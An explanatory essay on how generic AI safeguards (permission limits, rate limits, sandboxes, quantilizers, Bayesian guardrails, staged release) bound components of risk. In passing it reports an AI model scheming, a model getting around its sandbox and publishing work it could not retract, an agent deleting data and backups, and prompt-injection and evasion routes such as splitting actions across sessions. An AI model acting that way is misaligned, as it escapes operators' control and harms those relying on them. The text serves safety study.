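# Which components of risk generic AI safeguards bound

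## Five components of risk and what it means to bound one

A generic safeguard is a limit on an AI system that should hold whatever goes wrong. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, sending email or editing files) work in its systems but never gives it the payroll password. The agent may misread an instruction, obey a malicious one that an outsider hid in a document, or have a flaw that nobody has thought of, but in each case it still cannot log in to payroll. Safety engineers usually start instead by listing the things that could cause harm, then estimate how probable and how bad each one is and design protection against it. That list is hard to write for a general-purpose AI model, since one model drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions, and new versions bring new abilities. Generic safeguards are attractive because they don't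 need the list, but how far they can replace it depends on which part of the risk each one limits.

Six kinds of generic safeguard come up most often:

- A capability limit keeps the system from being able to do something at all, for example because its developers left a subject out of the training data.
- A permission limit fixes which files, accounts, tools and networks the system can reach, ideally only those that its present task needs.
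- A rate limit sets a maximum number or value of actions per hour or day, sometimes with a circuit breaker that halts the system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.
- An access restriction settles who may use the system, or who may obtain the model itself.
- Shutdown stops a system while it is running.
- Rollback returns the system, or the data it has changed, to an earlier state.

### Hazard, harm and risk

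Much of the vocabulary of safety engineering comes from a short guide that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. If the company above gave the agent the payroll password, the agent's access to it would be a hazard, a wrong transfer would be a hazardous event, and the harm would be someone's missing wages.

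What counts as harm depends on the definition chosen. The ISO machinery standard quoted in *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (Warren Forensics, 2022) limits harm to physical injury and damage to health. Under that definition, an AI agent wiping a customer database would not count as harm. A wider definition that includes loss of money and data suits AI agents better, because they handle so much of both.

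*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the ISO/IEC definitions to advanced AI. An engineer who has found a hazard can eliminate it or, failing that, reduce its likelihood or severity. Someone must then decide whether to accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk. These steps apply only to hazards that someone has found. ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected from *recognized* hazards, and they call it a misunderstanding to read the word as protection from all hazards. A system can therefore be safe in this sense and still hurt people in a way that no one identified. Generic safeguards are supposed to cover this gap.

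### Splitting risk five ways

Splitting risk into five components is more useful than splitting it into probability and severity, which are too coarse for judging a safeguard. A kill switch, for example, shortens an agent's failures without making them less frequent. Calling that a reduction in severity doesn't distinguish it from several other effects.

Likelihood is how often a harmful event happens in a stated period. Severity, in the narrow sense, is how much harm each affected person or asset suffers. The exposed population is everyone the event can harm, including people who never use the system and may not know it exists. Duration is how long the harm continues before somebody stops it. Reversibility is the share of the harm that somebody can later undo or compensate for.

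Others divide risk into different components. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two US Federal Reserve economists in their own names, adapts the formula that banks use for expected loan losses. Its three factors are the probability of a harmful action, the severity given harm, and the "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or dollars within the action's reach. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, varies six things: the intensity of the harm, its scale, how defenseless the target is, how many other systems depend on it, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether the damage can be undone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) collects longer lists, among them the EU Code of Practice's, which includes speed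 and cascading effects. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organizations to "assess and bound the risks upfront" and relates an agent's risk to the scope and reversibility of its actions and to its autonomy.

The five-part split has a practical advantage, though none of these splits is the correct one. Each part can in principle be expressed as a number, and a safeguard can change one without changing the others. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for quantitative risk models in general, because they show whether a measure lowers the likelihood of harm or its severity. They also concede that for some risks, including loss of control over an AI system, the range of possible outcomes is so wide that severity is hard to estimate at all.

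Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by what recovery is available, and adds a gate that by default asks for approval before actions in R2 and above. It also warns against using the classes as a substitute for severity, because an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm first. For example, a bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account can unfreeze it a week later and pay interest, but that doesn't undo all the harm if the customer's rent was due that week.

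### A simple model of expected harm

The five components fit into one formula:

> expected harm per year = events per year × average of (people exposed × harm per person per day × days × share not restored)

Suppose an agent causes two bad events a year. Each event affects 500 people and does each of them 3 units of harm a day for 4 days, and half of that harm is later repaired. One event then leaves 500 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 3,000 units of harm, and the expected harm for the year is 6,000 units. For harm that happens all at once, such as a payment that can't be reversed, the duration is 1 and the severity term includes the whole loss.

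Harm is hard to express in a single unit because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, nobody has a defensible way to convert between an exposed customer record, a lost dollar and a breach of the rules. The formula is therefore safest when applied to one kind of harm at a time.

The word "average" stands outside the bracket, so one multiplies the factors for each event before averaging the results. The order matters because the averages of the factors do not show whether high values occur in the same events. Suppose two events are equally likely. One harms 10 people by 1 unit each, for a total of 10, and the other harms 1,000 people by 100 units each, for a total of 100,000. The true mean is 50,005. Averaging the factors first gives 505 people and 50.5 units, whose product is about 25,500, roughly half the true mean. If the events instead harm 10 people by 100 units each and 1,000 people by 1 unit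 each, both total 1,000, and so does the true mean. The averages of the factors are the same as before, so their product is still about 25,500.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that the components of risk are correlated for AI agents, because one successful attack makes harmful actions more frequent, hinders detection and repair, and exposes accounts that the agent would normally leave alone. They simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, with 12 steps per session at which the agent could do damage and attacks in 3 percent of sessions. In an attacked session, the chance of a financially harmful action at each step rose from 0.4 to 18 percent, the recoverable share of the loss fell from 85 to 25 percent, and the reach of each action grew by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. Attacked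 sessions made up 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the inputs are invented, so the dollar figures do not predict losses in any real deployment. The mechanism is still plausible, so a limit that works well in ordinary sessions but fails during attacks may leave most of the expected harm in place.

Nagaraj and Lee also give a formula for likelihood, in which the chance of harm rises with the length of unsupervised work. If each step carries a chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. At 0.4 percent per step, 12 steps give 4.7 percent and 24 steps give 9.2 percent. They write that the chance grows more than proportionally with the number of steps, but in this example their formula gives slightly less than proportional growth. At 18 percent per step, 12 steps give 91 percent.

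### Ceilings, reductions, delays and transfers

Bounding a component of risk means stating a maximum for it, or ceiling, that holds for every hazard in some class, given a stated assumption. A ceiling is the strongest effect a safeguard can have. People often say a safeguard provides a ceiling when it has one of three weaker effects.

A reduction makes a component smaller without limiting how large it can still get. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a large improvement, but a firm that then runs ten times as many tasks could see as many cases as before. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, human review could not push the chance of an irreversible catastrophe below about 0.066 percent per session, which at a million sessions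 a year would mean about 660 catastrophes. Experts also describe reductions when they judge AI risk as a whole, though these are opinions rather than measurements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. They expected pragmatic countermeasures to lower the severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, but still gave each at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030.

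A delay spreads the same harm over a longer time. Suppose an agent starts mailing 10,000 customer records to a stranger, and a rate limit holds it to 100 an hour. If someone notices and stops it after five hours, it has mailed 500 records. If nobody notices, it has mailed all 10,000 after 100 hours. The rate limit caps the speed, but it caps the total only if someone is guaranteed to notice and stop the agent within a known time.

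A transfer moves harm to somebody else. ISO/IEC warn drafters of standards to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one. A deliberate adversary can also redirect harm in response to a safeguard. Nagaraj and Lee find that when an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, better detection diverts it toward the irreversible actions that detection cannot help with. Similarly, when a provider bans a fraudster who then moves to a competitor's model, the provider records fewer incidents but the victims are no better off. Chin distinguishes risks that stay with the parties to an activity from risks that spill over to third parties. Anyone who counts only a system's own users as the exposed population will miss the second kind and record some transfers as reductions.

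Six safeguards and five components of risk make thirty pairs. In each pair, the safeguard may cap the component, reduce it, delay it, transfer it or have no effect on it.

### What a ceiling rests on

A ceiling holds for every hazard except the failure of the limit itself. Every ceiling therefore comes with an enforcement assumption, a statement of what must be true of the safeguard for the ceiling to hold.

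*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an authorization system for agents that hand tasks on to other agents, and proves that the resources within reach never grow from one agent to the next. Each agent receives at most the permissions of the one before it and starts with that agent's usage already counted against a fixed budget. An attacker who takes over the third agent in the chain therefore gets no more than that agent's permissions and remaining budget. The paper is unusually explicit about what the proof assumes: the attacker cannot break into the servers that decide and enforce permissions, forge cryptographic signatures, or carry influence over from one session to another. The bound also requires someone to give every resource a sensible blast-radius score in advance. If any of these assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees a limit on what the attacker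 can reach.

An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", works only if the model obeys it, which is in doubt, so it is not an enforced limit. Muruaga insists that an approval step written into the prompt is not equivalent to one that outside software enforces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to grant a new authorization. That reach depends on the credentials, file permissions, network routes and tokens the agent actually holds, and a warning in the prompt removes none of them. Real permissions can mislead too, since an agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still be able to do so indirectly. ISO/IEC drew a comparable ranking for physical products, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second and instructions to the user last,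 because even well-designed guards can fail or be violated and people may not follow instructions.

Even rare failures of a limit can raise the average harm far above its cap. Suppose a limit caps the harm of any event at 1,000 units when it works, the same events average 1,000,000 units when it fails, and it fails in one harmful event out of a hundred. The average harm per event is then at most 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 units. That is about eleven times the cap, and over 90% of it comes from the events in which the limit fails. A failure rate of one in a hundred is optimistic if attackers look for ways to make the limit fail.

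A limit that holds may still do little to cap expected harm, because it bounds only one factor of a product. Suppose a permission limit guarantees that no event reaches more than 100 people. An error that causes each of them 1 unit of harm for one day causes 100 units in total. An error that causes each of them 100 units a day for 1,000 days causes 10 million, and the guarantee still holds. Capping expected harm requires a maximum for the event rate, the people exposed, the harm per person per day and the duration. The share not restored needs no separate limit because it cannot exceed 1.

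The exception is a ceiling of zero, which is more useful than any other ceiling. If an agent has no way to move money, it can do no harm by moving money, whatever the other factors are. This is why Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, which makes the catastrophic action structurally impossible, can deal with irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that neither review nor rollback affects such actions, but review sometimes catches an irreversible transfer before it goes out, as it did in their own earlier simulation.

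### How one company scores its safeguards

The chip and software company NVIDIA publishes a scoring method that sets safeguards against components of risk, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow through. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

> risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

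| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Frequency | very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | easily detected 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Predictability | localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The worst possible hazard scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. NVIDIA's engineers then record which attribute each safeguard improves. The document's template uses the example of a model that could spread disinformation and lists three measures. Blocking toxic prompts reduces likelihood, rate limiting reduces speed of onset, and an invisible watermark in the output raises detectability. Together they lower the score from 49 to 5. The 49 must be a placeholder, since no combination of the permitted points produces it. The nearest possible score is 48, which could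 fall to 5 if prompt blocking reduced the frequency from high to very low.

Rate limiting alone can substantially lower a risk score. If it turns an instantaneous hazard with the maximum score of 64 into a gradual one, the score falls to 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 40, a 37.5 percent reduction. If the hazard only slows to rapid, the score falls to 48.

The formula has no term for the number of people harmed or for how much harm each of them suffers. A leak of one person's home address gets the same score as a leak of ten million addresses if the two are equally frequent, sudden, permanent and hard to spot. NVIDIA accounts for the stakes separately, in a preliminary assessment that places each product in one of five categories by intended use, capabilities and autonomy. Healthcare ranks above retail, for example, and the category determines who must approve the product. But a safeguard that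 cut the exposed population from ten million to ten would not improve the hazard's score unless it also changed one of the five attributes.

The scoring also places safeguards differently from the five-component model. Simkin and colleagues list restrictions on a model's capabilities under predictability, rollback and withdrawal under duration, and user screening and request caps under speed of onset. User screening seems to reduce likelihood instead, because it keeps some people who would misuse the model from getting access. The attributes are loosely defined, with no figures for "high probability" or "rapid". Loose definitions are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and found that all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much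 risk the company will tolerate. Simkin and colleagues themselves play down the exact numbers and recommend the scores for comparing hazards or models.

The comparison goes wrong for rate limiting, though. A hazard that scores 64 is by definition latent, or hard to see, so slowing it down helps less because people may not have noticed it. Extra time helps most when a hazard is easy to detect, but the same rate limit lowers that hazard's score by only 15 points, from 40 to 25, compared with 24 points for the latent hazard.

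## The view that harm can be capped without naming the hazard

NVIDIA's scoring method starts from a named hazard. On a more ambitious view, engineers can cap the harm an AI system does without naming any hazard, by limiting every route through which it can act. The argument has four premises:

1. The system can cause harm only through its channels, meaning the tools, accounts, network connections and messages to people by which it affects the world.
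2. Its operators can list all of those channels.
3. Each channel has a maximum loss, which the operators know and which something other than the system itself enforces.
4. Several channels used together cannot cause more harm than the sum of their separate maximum losses.

If all four premises are true, total harm cannot exceed that sum, whatever goes wrong. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. The conclusion depends on the fourth, which is easy to overlook.

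The argument replaces a list of hazards with a list of channels. This seems like an improvement, since channels are easier to list when, as is usual, they exist because somebody granted them.

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a payment card with a $200 limit and permission to change one repository, a shared store of program code, which the company backs up every night. Five programmers use the repository, so losing everything since the last backup costs at most a day of their work, say $3,000, and restoring the backup takes $500 of staff time. The agent cannot send messages, so messages add no loss. The ceiling for one run is therefore $200 + $3,000 + $500 = $3,700, whatever makes the run go wrong.

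That figure covers severity, exposed population, duration and reversibility, but not likelihood. If the company runs the agent 300 times a year, the annual ceiling is $1.11 million. Nobody would expect every run to cause the maximum harm, but a lower figure requires evidence about how often runs go wrong.

The sum also depends on facts about the company's systems. The repository entry is right only if the agent can't reach the backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that deleted live data and then its backup, using one credential that both systems accepted. The entry also assumes that somebody checks the agent's code before it runs anywhere. If the company automatically installs new code on customers' machines, permission to change the repository gives the agent a way to reach every customer. The zero for messages is wrong if outsiders can see the agent's replies,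 because anything an agent can read may turn up in its output.

Even a spending limit like the $200 one, which looks like the safest entry, may be declared without being enforced. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a harness, the software that runs an agent and checks its work, whose maximum number of attempts an operator can calculate before a run. Each step in a job has a fixed number of attempts, and a step that fails may send work back to an earlier one for repair, up to *R* times in the whole job. The total is at most (*R* + 1) times the sum of the attempts allowed per step. Four steps with three attempts each give 12 attempts, and two permitted repairs raise the maximum to 36. At $5 an attempt that is $180, within the card's $200 limit. The repairs must come out of one shared allowance, since with separate allowances two steps could send work back to each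 other forever. The harness must also enforce the spending limit during an attempt, because a check between attempts lets the last one overshoot. When Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their own measurements to the paper, they found six cases of a limit that they had declared but enforced nowhere, including one in the assumptions of a proposition.

### How designers describe nested limits

Designers of agent systems often put one limit inside another. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this "blast radius control" and list five layers: a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs), file isolation, network restrictions, rate limits on calls to outside services and a budget cap. They write that the sandbox in Codex CLI, a coding agent, "guarantees bounded damage" and that this is why the agent can run in a fully automatic mode. They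 don't give a figure for the bound or report a test of it.

Anthropic made a similar claim when it added a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that the sandbox leaves even a successful prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in material that the agent reads) "fully isolated". The company says the sandbox restricts both files and network connections because an agent with an open network could send out any secret key it found on the machine, while an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

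Anthropic's later *How we contain Claude across products* is more careful, separating limits on what an agent tends to do from limits on what it can do. Training and filters limit what an agent tends to do, and they leave some risk. In one prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. Human approval also leaves some risk, since users accepted about 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. Limits on the environment restrict what an agent can do. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whoever is behind the attempt. The channel argument is most convincing in cases like this, where the ceiling is zero.

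A cap above zero is harder to defend. Anthropic says that an agent's theoretical blast radius grows with its capabilities as well as its access, and that it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the blast radius was too high. The same network connection can therefore have a higher maximum loss when a more capable model uses it. Critics go further and argue that nobody can put a maximum loss on a channel without naming hazards. Lists of channels can also be incomplete. After an attacker's instructions got files out through an approved web domain, Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Outsiders also have trouble checking these caps and lists. Willison (2026), a blogger who welcomed Anthropic's account, complains that sandbox documentation is rarely thorough, so he finds it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox.

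### Losses that do not add up

The fourth premise fails whenever two channels are harmless separately but harmful together. An agent that can only read confidential files discloses nothing, at least if nobody outside sees its output, and an agent that can only send email has nothing confidential to send. An agent that can do both can email the files to a competitor, causing a far larger loss than the two separate entries suggest.

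An engineer could fix the premise by listing every combination of channels separately, but the list grows quickly. Ten channels have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size.

Muruaga's authorization system uses a less demanding method. It records which kinds of action the agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Suppose that for each outcome the company wants to prevent, the list of forbidden pairs contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Then no series of permitted actions can lead to any of those outcomes, because the system will have recorded the first action in a pair before the agent attempts the second. The proof assumes that the list is complete, that it stays fixed during the session, and that the system checks actions one at a time.

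Muruaga tested how much completeness matters on InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks on agents. With the full list of pairs, none of 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. After Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9 percent did. The list did not stop attacks that needed only one permitted action, and 60.4 percent of the 510 direct-harm attacks still succeeded. An attacker can also split a pair across two sessions, because the record resets each session. Writing the list also requires first deciding which outcomes to prevent, so the method still needs part of a hazard list.

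### Quantilizers

The cleanest mathematical version of this view limits how far a system's choices can depart from choices people already trust, without listing the ways harm could occur. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. Taylor starts with a maximizer, a system that always takes the action with the highest expected score. If the score counts only money won on the stock market, it includes no penalty for causing a crash.

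A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from those at random in proportion to their trusted probabilities. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 1 percent.

The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Write *D*(*a*) for the trusted probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's. The quantilizer drops every action outside the best fraction and scales up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. Since the kept actions had a total probability of *q*, it multiplies each by 1/*q* (an action on the borderline may get less). So for every action:

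> *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives:

> expected cost under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*

The derivation doesn't depend on what the cost is, so the same inequality holds for money, injuries or damage that nobody has imagined. It also bounds expected cost as a whole, whereas each safeguard in the previous section limits one factor of it.

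With *q* = 0.01 and an expected cost of 0.001 under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. For example, the trusted distribution has this expected cost if it consists of 1,000 equally likely actions, one of which is a disaster with a cost of 1 while the rest cost nothing. The quantilizer picks at random from the ten best-scoring actions. If the disaster is among them, the quantilizer picks it with probability 0.1, so its expected cost equals the bound. If the disaster scores lower, the quantilizer never picks it. A maximizer would choose the disaster every time if it scored highest.

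No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A rule that made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before would break the guarantee, since that one action might account for all the harm. Within that limit, a rule gets the highest expected score by making the top-scoring actions 1/*q* times as likely as before and never choosing the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

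The bound is a multiple of the trusted distribution's expected harm, so it is useful only if that distribution is very safe. If 2 percent of trusted actions end in disaster, the bound for *q* = 0.01 is 200 percent, which rules out nothing. By a standard statistical rule, a record of *n* actions without a disaster shows with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Bounding a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of disaster at one in a million requires a trusted rate below one in 100 million, and showing that takes about 300 million actions without a disaster. The factor of 100 holds even for hazards that nobody has named, but calculating the bound requires someone to recognize the disasters in the record.

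The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. If ordinary actions often do great good or great harm, and the two cancel out on average, the quantilizer might keep the harmful ones and lose the good ones, so the baseline has to count the harm alone. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calculates that if actions can be better than their scores by up to *c*, the guaranteed performance falls by a further *c* × (1 − *q*)/*q*, or 99 times *c* at *q* = 0.01. If actions can be better or worse than their scores without limit, only copying the trusted distribution exactly has any guarantee.

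Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real goal. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing systems on all three tasks. But simply imitating the human demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing on two of them, including a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01. The quantilizers had to learn the trusted distribution from examples, so they were approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

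Repetition weakens the bound most. If a system quantilizes separately at each of *T* steps, each choice can be up to 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a sequence of choices can be up to (1/*q*)<sup>*T*</sup> times as likely. At *q* = 0.01, the factor for three steps is a million, which turns the baseline of 0.001 into a useless bound of 1,000.

The danger exists only if harm depends on the pattern of actions. For example, an agent might buy or sell one share every minute, where trusted traders do each half the time. One run of 20 trades might happen to trigger automatic selling at other firms. Trusted traders would produce that run about once in a million tries. With *q* = 0.5, the agent takes the better-scoring trade each minute, so if the scores happen to favor each trade in that run, it produces the run every time. If the harm of each step depends only on that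 step, the expected total harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted traders.

A system could avoid the problem by quantilizing once over whole plans, which keeps the factor at 1/*q* however long the plan is. However, this makes selection at each step much weaker. For ten separate choices to stay within an overall factor of 100, each can use a factor of only about 1.58, which means picking from the top 63 percent.

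*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method, related to the quantilizer, that gives an absolute bound. Like a quantilizer, it caps how much more likely a new system may make any action than a trusted system does, but it sets the cap from data. The user states a tolerable rate of violations, and the method reweights violations recorded under the trusted system to find how far the new one can depart from it while staying within that rate. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate caps improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The guarantee covers only the kind of violation the user has measured, whereas a quantilizer's covers every non-negative cost, but only as a multiple of an unknown baseline.

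### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the likelihood of harm directly in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their guardrail keeps many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as data come in. Before the agent acts, the guardrail finds the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. Developers don't have to write down what could go wrong, but the data must contain information about harm.

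A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the probability the system initially gave the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the plausible list. In that case, the most pessimistic theory on the list never understates the real chance of harm. Nobody knows that initial probability in practice, but if it were 1 percent and δ were 5 percent, α would have to be below 0.0005.

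A small α makes the list long, so the guardrail blocks more actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes when a payout is too high. With α near 0, it blocked almost every pull, so the player seldom died but won little. Deaths were frequent with α near 1 because it blocked few pulls. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

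The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, objects that checking this for a system deployed in the open world amounts to checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. Bengio and colleagues list relaxing the requirement as an open problem. They note that if the data are independent samples and the true theory is missing, the probabilities still settle on the theories closest to it. This doesn't restore the guarantee, because the closest theory overall can be badly wrong about rare events. A theory might predict a million ordinary payments better than any rival and still greatly underestimate the chance of fraud in an unusual one.

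## The view that generic safeguards buy time to find hazards

Quantilizers need a trusted baseline, and Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs a list of theories that includes the true one. Developers of general-purpose models often have neither, and many use generic limits for a more modest purpose. On this view, nobody can list every hazard before release, so the limits should keep the first failures small enough to learn from. Developers then study those failures, identify the hazards behind them and build specific protections against them.

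Feakins and colleagues write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events the developer of a frontier system (one of the most capable of its time) should identify. For example, engineers agree that a badly specified goal is a hazard, but it is less clear whether it is one in every system or only in a superintelligent system that schemes. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) applies a principle from risk management in other fields, that people who can't forecast the future should improve their ability to respond to it. It recommends building prototypes in sequence, with more control over each release than software companies usually exercise.

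### Safety cases that expect surprises

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In traditional engineering, it starts from a full list of hazards. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call such a list infeasible for AI because developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it. They propose a "discovery-driven" pattern instead.

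Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about their accounts. Under this pattern, the bank claims only that the assistant is safe for that task while certain controls are in place. It supports the claim with three arguments. A deductive argument shows that limits on access, isolation and request rates rule out some outcomes. A causal argument explains each hazard that testers have found, such as the assistant revealing its confidential instructions, and why its fix works. A statistical argument shows that the failure rate after the fix is below a threshold, with a stated confidence. The bank continues testing after launch and revises the case when it finds something new.

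Of these arguments, only the deductive one covers hazards that nobody has found yet, and for those hazards it depends entirely on the generic limits. The pattern is also still a template. Lee and colleagues tried their method on a real system, a government tool that helps to score tenders, but used a different pattern that compares the tool with human reviewers.

Such a safety case is temporary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. Once the system exceeds those margins, the developer must write a new case. The approach also assumes that somebody is looking for unknown hazards. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's safety framework 0 percent for identifying unknown risks because it included no procedure for finding them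 before release.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI found and addressed hazards in a model that works unsupervised for long periods, the one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring. The model then misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and once got around its sandbox restrictions. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews whole runs rather than single actions. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built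 the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so the replay is weak evidence about hazards that haven't appeared yet.

### Staged release

The main way to keep early failures small is to release a model in stages. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a sequence that starts with a small group of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring. Access then extends to verified commercial customers, researchers with credentials, and finally the general public. At each stage the developer collects information that helps it decide about the next.

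Suppose a service has 500 million users, and its developer releases a new model to a random 1 percent of them. If the model has a flaw that harms its users, the flaw can reach at most five million people until the developer widens the release. The staged release caps exposure to any such flaw, even one nobody has identified, but it doesn't limit how severely each person is harmed.

How useful the stage is for learning depends on how common the flaw is. The table gives average numbers for three flaws, assuming each user faces the same risk independently.

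| Share of users the flaw harms | Harmed in the 1% stage | Harmed after full release | Chance that the 1% stage harms anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | 5 | 4.9% |

Staged release works very well for the common flaw, provided that the developer notices it and stops. The 1 percent stage would probably miss the rarest flaw, but missing it matters little if each event harms only one person. If one event can harm a million people, five events after full release would be a catastrophe, and the flaw would most likely not have appeared during the 1 percent stage.

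The cap limits only the number of users, though, and five million people with a tool for writing fraudulent messages can reach far more than five million victims. The effects of OpenAI's internal trial also spread beyond its users. Access was limited, but the model posted its work, a better way to train a small language model, on a public code-sharing site. The disclosure was not disastrous, but the company could not undo it. Although it quickly withdrew the post, other people had already seen the method and used it.

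If a release starts with trusted users, a first stage without fraud is poor evidence about what fraudsters will do in the last stage, because verified customers rarely try to commit fraud with a model. Starting with a random 1 percent of users would provide better evidence because it would include some fraudsters, but it would also give them the model earlier.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have to be staged before the parameters are published because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, nobody can revoke the release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of models near the frontier to offer them as a closed service first, and to publish the parameters only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. *Open Technical Problems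 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an intermediate step in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, though how well that would resist theft is an open question. The absence of harm during closed service is only partial evidence that a model will be safe once published, because people who download it can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

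### What trouble-free operation proves

Suppose each run of a system independently has the same chance *p* of a harmful event. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that gives such a record at least a 5 percent chance solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this *p* is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three, the 95 percent confidence limit used for quantilizers above. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for surgical complications that had not yet happened, provided that *n* is above 30.

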